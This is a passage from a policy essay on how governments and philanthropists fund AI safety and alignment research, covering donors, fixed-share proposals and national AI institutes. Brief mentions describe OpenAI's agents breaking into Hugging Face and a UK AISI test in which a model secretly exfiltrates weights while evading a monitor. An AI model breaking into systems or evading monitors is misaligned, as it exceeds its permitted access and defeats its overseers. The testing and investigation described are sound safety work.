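*Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (Heutel, 2014) used the tax returns of American nonprofits to test whether private donations reduce government grants, which is the concern here, as well as how grants affect donations. Government grants attracted private donations, perhaps because donors took a grant as a sign of quality. Private donations seemed to reduce government grants, but the effect was not statistically significant. Most of these charities worked in areas that governments had funded for decades, whereas AI safety had hardly any public budget to displace when Coefficient began funding it.

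Agricultural research is a closer parallel. The Rockefeller Foundation began funding crop research in Mexico in 1943, and the work helped bring about the large rise in harvests known as the Green Revolution. Almost thirty years later, in 1971, governments joined foundations and development banks in a permanent group, CGIAR, to fund the research centers that had grown out of such programs.

AI safety donors can similarly point to people who trained on grants and later worked for governments. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now trains around 100 people at a time. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them in government institutes. 80,000 Hours writes that governments needed hundreds of people with the right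 experience when they set up those institutes, and that many came from nonprofits and had trained on grants. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient likewise credits the institutes to dozens of people who worked for years out of public view.

Coefficient and 80,000 Hours stand to benefit from this account, and governments might have found staff in universities and companies without their help, though surely more slowly. Donors seem to have made the institutes easier to build, but it doesn't follow that they caused governments to want them.

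Joint grants are weaker evidence. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British government agency ARIA are among the funders of a call for research on multi-agent safety worth up to $10 million, and private partners pay into the Alignment Project. We can't tell from ARIA's participation whether it would otherwise have funded the same research alone or ignored the subject.

So far, public budgets haven't shrunk as private giving has grown, although we might expect them to if governments were leaving the funding to donors. Coefficient doubled its commitments in 2025 and is nearly tripling them in 2026. During 2026 the White House asked Congress for a larger CAISI budget, and the British government gave AISI extra money. Both governments had other reasons to spend more, including security fears, so donations may still have kept public spending somewhat lower than it would otherwise have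 been.

Competition for researchers may be a bigger problem than competition between budgets. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, and its leader, Irving, came from AISI, a government institute. If Resolution recruits more of AISI's senior staff, private money will have weakened a public program without any minister deciding to cut it. Irving may do more good at Resolution than at AISI, but counting the full $160 million as new research would overstate the gain to the field.

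Some donors are now trying to get governments involved. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers around $10 million, in collaboration with the Swiss grantmaker Macroscopic, for work on how countries such as Canada, Japan and Germany can make AI safer. If that persuaded one of them to open an institute half the size of AISI, public spending would rise by about $40 million a year. Sacks would presumably call this a few rich people buying influence over policy, which is partly fair.

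### Whether the field is still short of money

Philanthropists can avoid part of the free-riding problem because they don't have to answer to the citizens of one country. A donor who cares equally about people everywhere would count the benefits of alignment research to the whole world. In principle, such a donor with enough money would fund research up to the globally optimal level.

Coefficient stops far short of that. It aims for grants in which each dollar helps people at least 2,000 times as much as giving it to someone who earns $50,000. A project that did 1,000 times as much good would miss the bar, although under Samuelson's condition its benefits to the world would far outweigh its cost. Coefficient sets the bar high because it has limited money and many causes to choose from. If its estimates are even roughly right, much worthwhile research goes unfunded. But grantmakers in AI safety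 rely mostly on judgment and conversations with colleagues rather than calculations, so the bar is less exact than it sounds.

Money may also no longer be the main obstacle. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* called efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded". By September 2026, the organization said it was limited mainly by staff time, and that the field had more promising projects than people to work on them. Muehlhauser has estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that the money would usually sit in an account for another year without one.

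Governments may need to do more than add money. Giving $50 million to existing, overworked grantmakers may achieve little in the short term. Hiring government program officers or training new researchers would relieve a shortage of staff and researchers that donors haven't been able to fix quickly.

### Dependence on a few fortunes

Losing a large donor can suddenly leave a field short of money. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the staff of its founder's Future Fund resigned and warned grantees that the fund would probably not honor many of its commitments. Donors may also give less than they announce. Manifund notes that the Navigation Fund once said it was giving AI safety $20 million a year, but that this seems not to have happened.

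Having several funders only partly protects a grantee, because those funders may draw on the same donor. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, raised over $30 million in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). This spread its risk at the time, but Moskovitz's money now reaches grantees through both Coefficient and SFF. Resolution began with Coefficient as its only funder, though it hopes to find others.

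New donors include the German investor Jan Beckers, who has committed €50 million over three to seven years, and Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen people, none of whom dominates. The largest new source is likely to be the AI industry. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. A twentieth of that, about $2 billion a year, would exceed what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

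Such money would rise and fall with the price of AI shares. Chen (2026), who founded Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily invested in AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent cited Claude's estimate of 10% and thought the chance might be higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, since money for safety would be worth less if AI had stalled. But share prices can collapse because of competition or debt while the technology keeps improving, as happened with internet companies after 2000.

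Philanthropic funding can also create a conflict of interest. Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, depends on grants from Coefficient. If Coefficient's donors held most of their wealth in AI shares, an alarming finding could make them poorer. The blog post *Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes this complaint about SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. SaferAI's main funder, Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. The post concedes that three downgrades suggest the ratings aren't simply friendly, but argues that SaferAI should still publish a conflict-of-interest policy.

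To avoid profiting from its own policy grants, Coefficient will by default give the shares it gets from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This arrangement doesn't cover its donors' other holdings. Astralis goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. If every safety group did the same, the field would turn away most of the new money.

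### Who chooses the research

A funder that supplies more than half of a field's money largely decides what the field works on. Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety donors, as its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, so its views affect their grants as well as its own. A typical Coefficient grant needs approval from only one person besides the investigator who proposed it. Staff increasingly look for founders themselves, and closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. A researcher with an unfashionable idea and no contacts at Coefficient may struggle to get the idea considered.

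Berger's Coefficient Giving letter warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" and describes spreading funding across different views of the future. SFF gives about forty people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each to make quick grants at their own discretion. Governments also steer research. Companies and defense agencies helped choose the problems for AI Forge, an agenda few academics would consider neutral.

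The public has no vote on these donors, although it bears some of the cost when they deduct their gifts from their taxes. It also can't always see what they fund. Coefficient's public grant database omits the Resolution grant, the more than $70 million for Redwood, and the $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety, though Coefficient has announced all three elsewhere. SFF publishes its recommendations, but in October 2026 it withdrew one because it objected to public statements by the recipient. An American government agency would have found it much harder to penalize someone for lawful speech.

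Public bodies aren't always more open than private donors, as AISI's single-line budget and CAISI's recent silence show. Donors can also support work that embarrasses a government or contradicts its policy. The best safeguard would be to have both kinds of funder, so that each can pay for work the other refuses to fund.

### What governments can supply that donors can't

Legal access to models matters most. Redwood could examine OpenAI's agents because OpenAI invited it, but a company that wants to keep an incident quiet can refuse, and donors can't compel it to cooperate. A legislature can require developers to let independent researchers study their strongest models. This would also make private funding more effective, since Resolution doesn't plan any large training runs and so won't have a leading model of its own.

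Governments also hold classified information, such as what their intelligence agencies know about attacks on AI companies or about foreign military systems. Donors can't give the researchers they fund security clearance, and researchers without it may spend years on a threat that officials know is minor, or never hear of a serious one.

Steady funding is a less certain advantage of government money, since Britain's budgets are provisional and the NSF grants were delayed. Coefficient, by contrast, has promised the research group Epoch AI $68 million over three years. Private donors are also much faster. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation, and the mathematicians' institute got its first $10 million after twelve days.

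Governments would be most useful as steady funders after a crash in AI shares. Their tax revenue would fall too, but they could borrow to keep laboratories open while donors waited for their fortunes to recover. To do that well, they would need programs and knowledgeable staff in place before the crash, because they can't assemble them in the middle of a crisis.

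## Proposals to reserve a fixed share of AI research budgets for safety

Some scientists want a fixed share of every AI research budget, usually one third, to go to safety, instead of having governments and donors decide the amount each year. Safety funding would then grow whenever capability funding did, and each country could see whether the others were doing their part. But someone would have to decide which research counts as safety, and the rule would give funders a new reason to label other work as safety research.

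### Who has proposed a share

The best-known proposal appears in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). The paper came out on October 24, 2023, a week before an international AI safety summit in Britain (Insurance Journal, 2023), and was published in *Science* in May 2024. It called on large technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on a list of research problems and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". It estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. If spending follows the same pattern, one third would be at least a tenfold increase. The paper doesn't derive the one-third figure from costs and benefits, so the figure reflects a judgment that the current balance is badly wrong rather than an estimate of the globally optimal share.

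A week later, scientists from China and the West published the first statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the series of meetings that later produced the Venice statement. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they asked leading developers to commit at least "one third of their AI R&D" spending to safety, and government agencies to fund academic and nonprofit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". They did not specify which budget the government proportion applied to. The Chinese text has the same fraction, but it describes AI safety as a common interest of the world, while the English text uses the phrase "global public good".

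Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the organizers, later said that many governments, including China's, had used the Dialogues' statements in making policy (quoted in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). This does not show that any of them adopted the one-third share. More recent official documents do not use percentages. The House bill to put CAISI into law would authorize a sum in dollars. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the accord six AI and chip companies joined at the White House in September 2026 reserves no computing power for safety research. In the second Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) want investment in safety to keep pace with capability, but they list research priorities rather than propose a policy.

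The newest proposals would reserve computing power. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the US government require leading AI companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research or donate it to safety nonprofits. OpenAI had already promised to reserve a share of its own computing power for safety research.

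| Date | Proposed by | Who would set money or computing power aside | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI | 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years |
| October 2023 | Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | Major technology companies and public funders | At least one third of AI research budgets |
| October 2023 | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Leading developers, and government agencies "in at least the same proportion" | At least one third of AI research spending |
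| August 2026 | AI Futures Project | Leading American AI companies | 5% of computing power at first, later perhaps 25% |

### What a rule would have to define

The research problems listed in the *Science* paper go well beyond alignment. They include making models honest and understanding how models work, but also reducing bias and defending against cyberattacks and biological threats. If cyber defense and biosecurity count as safety, Britain already nearly meets the target, with £695 million for safety (30% of the total) and £1.6 billion for capability. If only AISI counts as safety, and all the support for industry counts as capability, safety's share is about 9%. These budgets pay for more than research, but they show that a minister could come close to the target by choosing a broad definition of safety.

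Researchers also disagree about what counts as safety research. The International Dialogues included governance research in the share they proposed for governments, whereas Song and colleagues excluded policy research from the first Singapore Consensus and acknowledged that authors' definitions differ.

A fixed-share rule also has to define the total AI research budget. A government can meet a one-third rule by labelling capability research as safety research, or as something other than AI research. If it moved half of its AI research budget to a heading such as "digital infrastructure", it would have to spend only half as much on safety. A rule that covered only science agencies would leave out military AI.

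The share a company spends on safety can depend on whether it is measured in computing power, staff or salaries. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It would have to raise that share more than fivefold to reach one third. But safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the share of computing power doesn't measure total effort, as the company cautioned in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Safety's share of staff or salaries could be much higher.

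Publications are easier to count than spending, but they are a worse guide to how much of a company's research budget goes to safety. The blog post *How much of AI labs research is safety* used a language model to classify research from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by title. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with the other two, because adding a paper to an index, as Google DeepMind does, is not the same as putting a post on a company's front page.

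Someone also has to check the figures. Gan notes that Anthropic's 6% rests on best-effort labels for a single week, and that the company plans its computing power as one pool and doesn't account for each task separately. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will bring in evaluators from several outside organizations to monitor such figures. That would be an improvement, though Anthropic could stop inviting them.

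### One third, 10% and 3% of a real budget

The president requested $655.2 million for AI research at NSF for fiscal 2027. If none of that were for safety, the government could reach a given share by moving money within the budget or by adding new money. Adding new money would require more safety funding to reach the same share, because it would also increase the total.

| Share for safety | If NSF moves existing money | If Congress adds new money |
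|---|---|---|
| One third | $218.4 million | $327.6 million |
| 10% | $65.5 million | $72.8 million |
| 3% | $19.7 million | $20.3 million |

A three percent share would roughly equal what the House bill would authorize for CAISI each year. A one-third share would exceed what Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, gave to technical safety research in 2025. That larger share would fund about 145 projects a year at the price DARPA and NSF expect to pay in the next round of AI Forge, while nearly 130 universities and other institutions responded when DARPA asked who was interested.

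Moving existing money to safety would cut NSF's other AI research by a third, and the computer scientists who depend on those grants would surely oppose it. Adding new money would meet less opposition at universities but more in Congress.

The amount reserved for safety depends more on the size of the total budget than on the percentage chosen. Of the $5 billion for AI in science that Kovac reported, one third would be about $1.67 billion and 3% would be $150 million. But the $5 billion is only a pledge with no stated period, so any share reserved for safety would also be a pledge.

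### The genome project's reserved share

Governments have reserved a share of a research budget before. When the United States began the Human Genome Project in 1990, the two agencies in charge set aside 3% of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social questions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) later raised its share to 5%, and in 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum for NIH.

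The money created a field in which scholars studied what would happen if employers or insurers could see people's genetic test results. Their work contributed to the long debate that ended in the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars health insurers and employers from using such results against people. Critics complained that the program produced many papers but little policy, since it had no authority over how anyone used genetic information. Some in Congress wanted an independent body to turn the findings into recommendations. Others doubted that scholars would criticize a project that paid their salaries.

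The genome program's reserved share lasted because it was simple to check. NIH ran both budgets, and researchers could not easily pass off DNA sequencing as a study of insurance law. Alignment research is much more similar to the AI research it is supposed to balance, so a reserved share for it would be harder to check. The genome program's share also paid for studies of a technology's consequences, whereas alignment researchers try to change the technology itself, so their results are more directly useful to the people building it.

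### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the effort over the next four years. Less than a year later it disbanded the team of about 25 people, after both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work, and they said the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI divided its computing power every quarter, and managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and the team lost its most influential advocate. One said it had been bad from the start. OpenAI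 did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

The promise was too vaguely defined for anyone to say when OpenAI was breaking it. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last. The words "secured to date" mattered even more, because they tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If that computing power doubled every year, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving the team only 2.5% of the total in the fourth year under the 20% reading, or 0.6% under the 5% reading.

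A public rule could avoid these mistakes by applying the share to each year's budget and naming an auditor. But when Sutskever left, the team lost a senior person who wanted the promise kept, and a rule could not so easily provide someone like that.

### Relabeling

An AI company under a one-third rule would look for, and find, plenty of research it already does that could pass as safety, such as its work on human feedback. Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", and "safety-adjacent" could cover much of a company's research.

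AI Futures Project has the best answer so far to the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research. It would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from whatever computing power they counted as safety. A company that used this computing power for capability research would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, instead of judging which kind of research it was. Publication would also make the research a public good that laboratories in other countries could use, which a spending rule alone would not do.

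However, companies might keep their newest methods out of these experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to the newest models. Some safety findings are also too dangerous to publish. The proposal therefore allows exceptions, but auditors would have to judge them, which again requires difficult distinctions. The required share would start at 5%, low enough that little harm would follow if companies spent all of it on capability, and would rise towards 25% only if the system seemed to work.

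The same remedy is easier to apply to public grants, because academics already want to publish. A science agency could count a grant towards the share only if the results were open and outside reviewers agreed that the project reduced risk. Some relabeling would still happen, but probably much less than if each agency classified its own grants.

### Too much money, or money at the wrong time

If governments reserved a third of the budget for safety all at once, the available researchers might not be able to use all of it well. Governments could phase the share in over several years and carry unspent money forward. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also suggest prizes and *advance market commitments*, in which a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if somebody develops it. In both cases, the funder pays only after somebody produces a result.

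A more basic objection is that a fixed share tracks capability spending rather than danger. A government that halved its AI research budget would also halve its safety research, even though the models its citizens use might be as risky as before. IFP, an American think tank, proposes shifting resources only once automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk. Some would go to making that research safer and some to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would match spending to need better, but someone would have to measure the danger in time. AI Futures Project would itself rather limit each company's estimated risk than reserve a share of its compute for safety, but it concedes that such limits may do little for long-term alignment research, because companies would focus on the risks auditors were currently measuring. A modest fixed share could protect long-term research, while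 risk thresholds could be used to shift resources in emergencies.

The best share may also change over time. Gan, an economist, modeled a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers during 18 months of very fast progress. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the company puts 5% into safety. Raising the share to a constant 15% or so, with the extra computing power taken from customers, lowers the chance to 58%. A schedule that starts above one third and falls to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint lowers it to 51%, while taking the same amount of computing power from customers. Early safety research helps more because it makes every later stage safer.

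The probabilities come from assumed inputs, so the comparison between the two schedules is more informative than the numbers. The comparison supports the opposite of AI Futures Project's plan, which is to start with a low share and raise it. The conclusions differ because the regulator in Gan's model can already recognize safety research, while AI Futures Project wants time to find out whether auditors can.

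Gan's model also weakens the common objection that nobody should fix a share before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tried thirteen versions of how it might work. In the ten where safety research did not also advance capability, choosing a constant share in advance raised the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.3 percentage points compared with choosing the best constant share with full knowledge. When safety research did advance capability, the increase could reach 5.9 points at the same cost limit. In the model, knowing whether safety research would speed up capability was more useful than knowing how productive it would be.

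### Would a common percentage reduce free-riding?

Governments sharing a cost have to agree on who pays what, and each can find a formula that favors itself. A single percentage is easy to state, looks fair, and makes a small country's effort comparable with a large one's. Twenty million dollars might be generous for Denmark but would be trivial for the United States.

In the $40 billion example, such an agreement could bring alignment spending to the global optimum. Suppose the eleven countries together spend $120 billion a year on AI research, each in proportion to its share of the benefits of alignment. If each puts one third of its budget into alignment research, the total is $40 billion.

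| Country | Pays without the rule | Pays under the rule | Net gain from the rule | Extra gain if it alone then quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 billion | $10 billion | $13.9 billion | $7.1 billion |
| B | Nothing | $8 billion | $3.1 billion | $6.2 billion |
| C | Nothing | $6 billion | $2.3 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Each of the eight others | Nothing | $2 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.9 billion |

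All eleven countries have reason to sign because each is better off with the rule than without it. But each would do even better by letting the others pay. One of the small countries, for example, would save $2 billion by quitting and lose only about $0.1 billion in benefits. The fixed percentage settles how much each country should contribute, but it does not reduce the incentive to free-ride.

In practice, countries' safety spending would not match their benefits so closely. A country that does no AI research would owe nothing, even if its whole population used foreign models. Governments would also need to agree on one definition of safety, or Britain could report its safety share as either 30% or 9% for the same spending.

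In 2014, NATO members agreed to move towards a common target of spending 2% of national income on defense within a decade. In 2021, most were still below it. The target had made it easy to identify the countries that fell short, but it was Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 that led many of them to raise spending much faster.

A published share could still help governments that want to cooperate but don't want to be the only ones paying. Each could promise to maintain its share as long as the others did, and to cut it if they stopped. That works only if governments can check each other's figures. Allies might permit this, but China and the United States are much less likely to open their military AI budgets to each other. A rule that excluded military budgets would miss some of the research each most wants to know about.

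## National AI institutes and joint research funds

A common percentage would set each government's contribution without giving it a reason to pay. Governments have set up national AI institutes, a network that connects them, and the Alignment Project, a joint fund for alignment research. The institutes have clearly increased safety testing but have added less to alignment research. Some of the money in the joint fund would probably have gone to similar work anyway.

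### What the institutes do with their money

Britain's institute, UK AISI, tests leading models before companies release them, advises policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and researches ways to reduce the risks of AI, partly through grants. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public research computers worth over £1.5 billion.

Much of UK AISI's research measures the dangers of AI. Its *Our Research Agenda* covers six kinds of risk: hacking, dangerous science, other crime, AI systems acting on their own, manipulation of people, and harm to society as a whole. When the institute published the agenda, it had built more than 80 automated tests of hacking skill and 50 tasks that measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one test, a model does an ordinary job while trying to smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that make it work,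 without a monitor noticing. Such a test can show developers that they have a problem, but they still need alignment research to fix it.

AISI does some alignment research itself. It doesn't publish how much it spends on this, but it names alignment as one of seven examples of its research areas. If it divided its £66 million annual budget equally among the seven, alignment would get about £9 million, or £19 million including control. The actual division could be very different.

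AISI also runs three grant programs, of which only the Alignment Project is specifically for alignment. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the other two: the broader Challenge Fund and a systemic safety grants program that supports 20 projects on making society more resilient. In the United States, CAISI mostly does testing.

### Why a country might pay for its own institute

Olson and Zeckhauser found that allies contribute more when the same spending also brings them benefits they don't have to share. An AI institute brings its government several such benefits. Ministers get advice from people who understand the leading models and don't work for the companies selling them. The UK's AISI examines models before their release and learns how the companies develop them, so British officials can find out what a new model can do before criminals have it. If a government's experts find a serious fault,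 the government also has some influence over what the developer does next.

When Britain pays to test an AI system for its own protection, other countries also benefit if the developer fixes a fault that the test finds. A government acting in its national interest can therefore fund part of the global public good.

In the $40 billion example, country B paid nothing because another dollar was worth only 80 cents to it. Suppose the first $1 billion B spends at home also brings it 30 cents per dollar in expertise and influence. Each of those dollars is now worth $1.10 to B, so it spends the $1 billion. In the strict version of the model, country A responds by cutting its own spending from $10 billion to $9 billion, and the world total stays the same. The real institutes probably did not have this effect, because American safety spending was too small for AISI to displace much of it.

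However, these national benefits come mostly from testing. A government that tests a model can keep what it learns to itself, but if it pays for a better training method and publishes it, everyone else gets the method too. Self-interested governments will therefore tend to create institutes that test a lot and do less alignment research.

The benefits may also shrink as more countries open institutes. A company that gives two governments early access to a model may refuse to give it to thirty, since each extra tester adds delay and increases the risk of a leak. A country that starts late would then gain the expertise but less access and influence.

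### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement (2024), the network called itself a "forum". Members planned to share research, develop common testing methods, agree on how to interpret results, and involve countries at all levels of development.

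The network has narrowed its work since then. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In early 2026 its members agreed, for example, that testers should decide what a test is for before running it, report how uncertain the results are, and check whether safeguards work in different languages (UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). When the members met in Seoul in July 2026, they had just completed their first joint guidance for independent testers (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)).

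This work can help institutes do more with their existing budgets. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Until institutes agree on methods, Kenya can't safely rely on a British test and may have to repeat it. The French institute advises testers with little money to first ask what decision a test would inform, and to start with quick tests to see whether a longer one is worthwhile.

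The network appears to have no research fund of its own. When it launched, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research, but this was the total of separate pledges by governments and foundations.

| Funder | Pledge |
|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million in one year |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | About $1.4 million a year |
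| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| AI Safety Fund, set up by AI developers and philanthropists | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

The pledges total about $11 million if we count only one year of the Korean and Australian money. The research was on synthetic content, such as faked images and voices used for fraud, which is a safety problem but not an alignment problem. The American pledge was also meant to spread safe AI in poorer countries, and the US government closed USAID in 2025, so some of that money may never have arrived.

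### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is much closer to the kind of funding the public good argument supports. AISI launched it on July 30, 2025 with £15 million, and researchers in any country could apply. By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

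Sixteen organizations support it, but few have said how much they gave.

| Funders | Amount announced separately |
|---|---|
| Britain: AISI, UKRI and ARIA | None |
| Canada: the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a research organization | C$1 million |
| Australia: its AI Safety Institute | None |
| Companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic | £5.6 million, from OpenAI |
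| Foundations and investors: Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy | None |

OpenAI says it contributed $7.5 million, which is about a fifth of the total and almost half of the £12 million added after the launch. Canada contributed about 2% of the total. The remaining £21 million or so has no public breakdown. Even if the British government provided all of it, that would be less than a third of AISI's annual budget.

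The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and the fund supported 60, or about one in thirteen. The applications are better evidence of demand than the 130 or so responses to DARPA, because applicants had to propose a project. But AISI had invited people new to the subject to apply, so many of the rejected proposals may have been weak.

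The grants average about £450,000. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose end result follows a known probability distribution, which could help developers predict what kind of model they will get. A group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is studying, among other things, how designers could influence an AI system's behavior by choosing what it remembers and forgets.

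Some of the projects address areas that companies tend to neglect. Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for guarantees about how several AI agents will behave together. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do little work of this kind. Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is adapting statistical methods to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to detect, which would help with the rare failures Großmann warns about.

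Britain is at least partly funding some research at Stanford, Yale and MIT. A government that counted only benefits to its own people would be unlikely to do this. Britain does benefit, though, because AISI's researchers work with the grantees and get to know an international field, and ministers can present Britain as the field's leader.

Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project fits national interest more closely. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that CIFAR's money goes to four projects, all in Canada, which receive C$165,000 each for one year and possibly a second. The Canadian minister responsible for AI said that funding them would build economic resilience and strengthen the country's position as a leader. In a *pooled fund*, several governments or donors pay into one fund, which awards grants under common rules. The Alignment Project is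 only partly a pooled fund, because Canada joined the common competition but spent its money on Canadian projects.

### How much of the money is new

If every funder would have paid for similar research anyway, the Alignment Project has only changed who chooses it. The foundations that already specialized in AI safety are the most likely to have paid anyway. CIFAR, which had its own program of safety grants and counts the four projects among the sixteen it now supports, may have done so too. The money from UKRI and ARIA might otherwise have funded other British research.

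It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's $7.5 million gift increased the total amount of alignment research, because the company already does such research and could have spent the money on its own staff. But independent researchers will probably publish more of their findings than OpenAI's staff would, and AISI, rather than OpenAI, organizes the selection of projects. The gift may therefore have moved money from private research to a public good even if it didn't increase the total.

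AISI asks applicants to its Challenge Fund for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The condition is sensible, but applicants have an incentive to say they meet it. Crowding out also depends on what the funders would otherwise have done with their money, which the condition can't show.

The joint fund has an advantage even if none of its money is new, because sixteen funders could share one application process and one set of expert reviewers. According to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, a researcher was to spend four weeks helping each shortlisted applicant improve their proposal. Coefficient Giving has more good projects than staff to assess them, so a public body that assesses projects well can make private money more useful. However, the joint fund took almost seven months from opening applications to announcing grants, compared with six weeks for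 Resolution's $160 million.

The fund also hasn't lasted as planned. In February, AISI said a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar program was "unlikely" in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The extra £120 million that AISI received in October could easily pay for another round, but the government hasn't promised one, so researchers who moved into alignment because of the first grants can't yet count on further grants from the fund.

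### Why a coalition might fall apart

The Alignment Project is small enough for funders to join without worrying much about free-riding. A fund worth billions would be different, as we can see from the three largest countries in the $40 billion example. A, B and C receive 25%, 20% and 15% of the world's benefit. If they act together, they count 60% of the benefit and fund

0.60 × $40 billion = $24 billion

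The world gains about $21 billion more, after costs, than if A paid $10 billion alone. That is over four-fifths of the gain from full cooperation among all eleven countries. Negotiators could therefore leave out the eight small countries without losing much, although those countries would receive about $14 billion in benefits without contributing.

Suppose that the three members split the cost in proportion to their shares, so that A pays $10 billion, B $8 billion and C $6 billion. If C leaves, A and B still want to fund $18 billion. C's loss is then

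$6 billion × ln(24/18) ≈ $1.7 billion

C saves $6 billion by leaving, so it leaves. B then has the same incentive. By leaving, B saves $8 billion and loses about $4.7 billion, because A goes back to paying $10 billion alone.

Country C has little reason to join. Raising total funding from $10 billion to $24 billion is worth about $5.3 billion to C, which is less than its $6 billion contribution. B would also lose about $1 billion, while A would gain about $8.8 billion without paying more. The three countries together would gain $7 billion, so a deal is possible, but A would have to pay more than its proportional share.

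Under a *minimum-participation rule*, an agreement takes effect only if enough countries join. If all three have to take part and C stays out, funding falls to $10 billion and C loses $5.3 billion in benefits. This is much more than $1.7 billion, but still not enough to make C pay $6 billion.

*Matching grants* can solve that problem by lowering C's cost. Suppose that A pays the first $10 billion alone, and then for every dollar C pays, B adds $1.33 and A adds $1.67. Each dollar from C now buys four dollars of research, so C wants to continue until the total reaches $24 billion. C will then have paid $3.5 billion, B $4.7 billion and A $15.8 billion. Compared with when A paid alone, A is better off by $2.9 billion, B by $2.3 billion and C by $1.8 billion.

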